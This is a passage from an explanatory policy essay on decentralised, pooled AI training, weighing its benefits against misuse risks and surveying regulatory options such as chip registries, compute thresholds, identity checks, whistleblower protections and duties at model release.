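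Stopping a run does not remove the copies participants already hold. Pluralis's design is safer here than Covenant-72B's, because each participant normally holds only one stage of the model. If the protection against copying worked, a model could run only while enough machines cooperated, and no contributor could take it elsewhere. That protection would also make the model harder for outside researchers to examine.

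Supporters of pooled training see the loss of central control as its main benefit. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) treats the concentration of computing power as a bottleneck, and argues that networks of smaller participants could train capable models if the work could be divided into pieces that suit consumer hardware. Pluralis-8B met this demanding condition for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, with a lot of help from the company's own machines.

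The case for decentralization is stronger where it doesn't depend on matching the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few companies. Pooled training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without the owners handing it over. A hospital or a small country might value such a model even if it was years behind the best one. Banning all large pooled runs would remove these benefits along with the risks, which is one reason *Distributed and Decentralised Training* takes no position on whether decentralization is good overall. It recommends assessing how much risk a pooled model adds to the risk from other models.

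### What regulators could do

Most of the proposed responses follow the hardware, the people or the finished model.

A chip registry would record who owns AI chips and where they are. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and searching for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work. A registry would easily have covered the servers used for Covenant-72B, but it would be of little use for the gaming cards used for Pluralis-8B, which anyone can buy in shops. It would also have to become stricter as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to a single H100 after two and a half years to give the same protection.

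Scher and colleagues accept this, and doubt that governments could or should monitor consumer computers. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, so that the compute needed for dangerous models stops falling. These restrictions would keep their thresholds useful for longer, but would greatly reduce scientific freedom. They would probably also cover some of the research that pooled training depends on.

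Less drastic measures include identity checks on customers who rent a lot of computing power, monitoring of the work they run, and cooperation between cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that work on identity checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. It predicts that export controls on chips will remain useful, since training over slow connections does not reduce the number of chips a run needs and, if anything, increases it because the training is less efficient.

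Whistleblowers can reveal a run that inspectors would miss. Rahman recommends relying on them alongside chip tracking and forensic accounting, which looks for hidden projects in financial records. California already protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. Contributors to a pooled run are not employees, so these provisions would not protect them. Extending the provisions to contractors and contributors would be a small change, and would help most when an organiser hid what a run was for.

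Duties at release have the advantage of not depending on where the training happened. The EU's rules apply when someone first offers a model on the EU market, and California's report is due when a developer deploys one. Both work for pooled runs if an organiser releases the model under its own name, but fail if someone publishes it anonymously. The hosting site would not be responsible either, because in the Commission's example the provider is the person who developed and uploaded the model.

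Projects that need investors, customers or a rising token price are unlikely to release a model anonymously. Anonymous release is more plausible from a contributor who leaks a copy or a group that wants to avoid the rules. Regulators could require large repositories to get the name of a provider before hosting a model above a compute threshold. This would make an anonymous model harder to find, though people could still share it in other ways.

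Governments may do better to prepare for pooled models than to try to stop every copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls for more research on how society can withstand the misuse of widely available AI, and suggests governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. Covenant-72B was more than two and a half years behind a comparable open model. If later pooled runs trail by as much, governments will see each dangerous capability first in the models of a few large companies, and will have that long to prepare for its spread.
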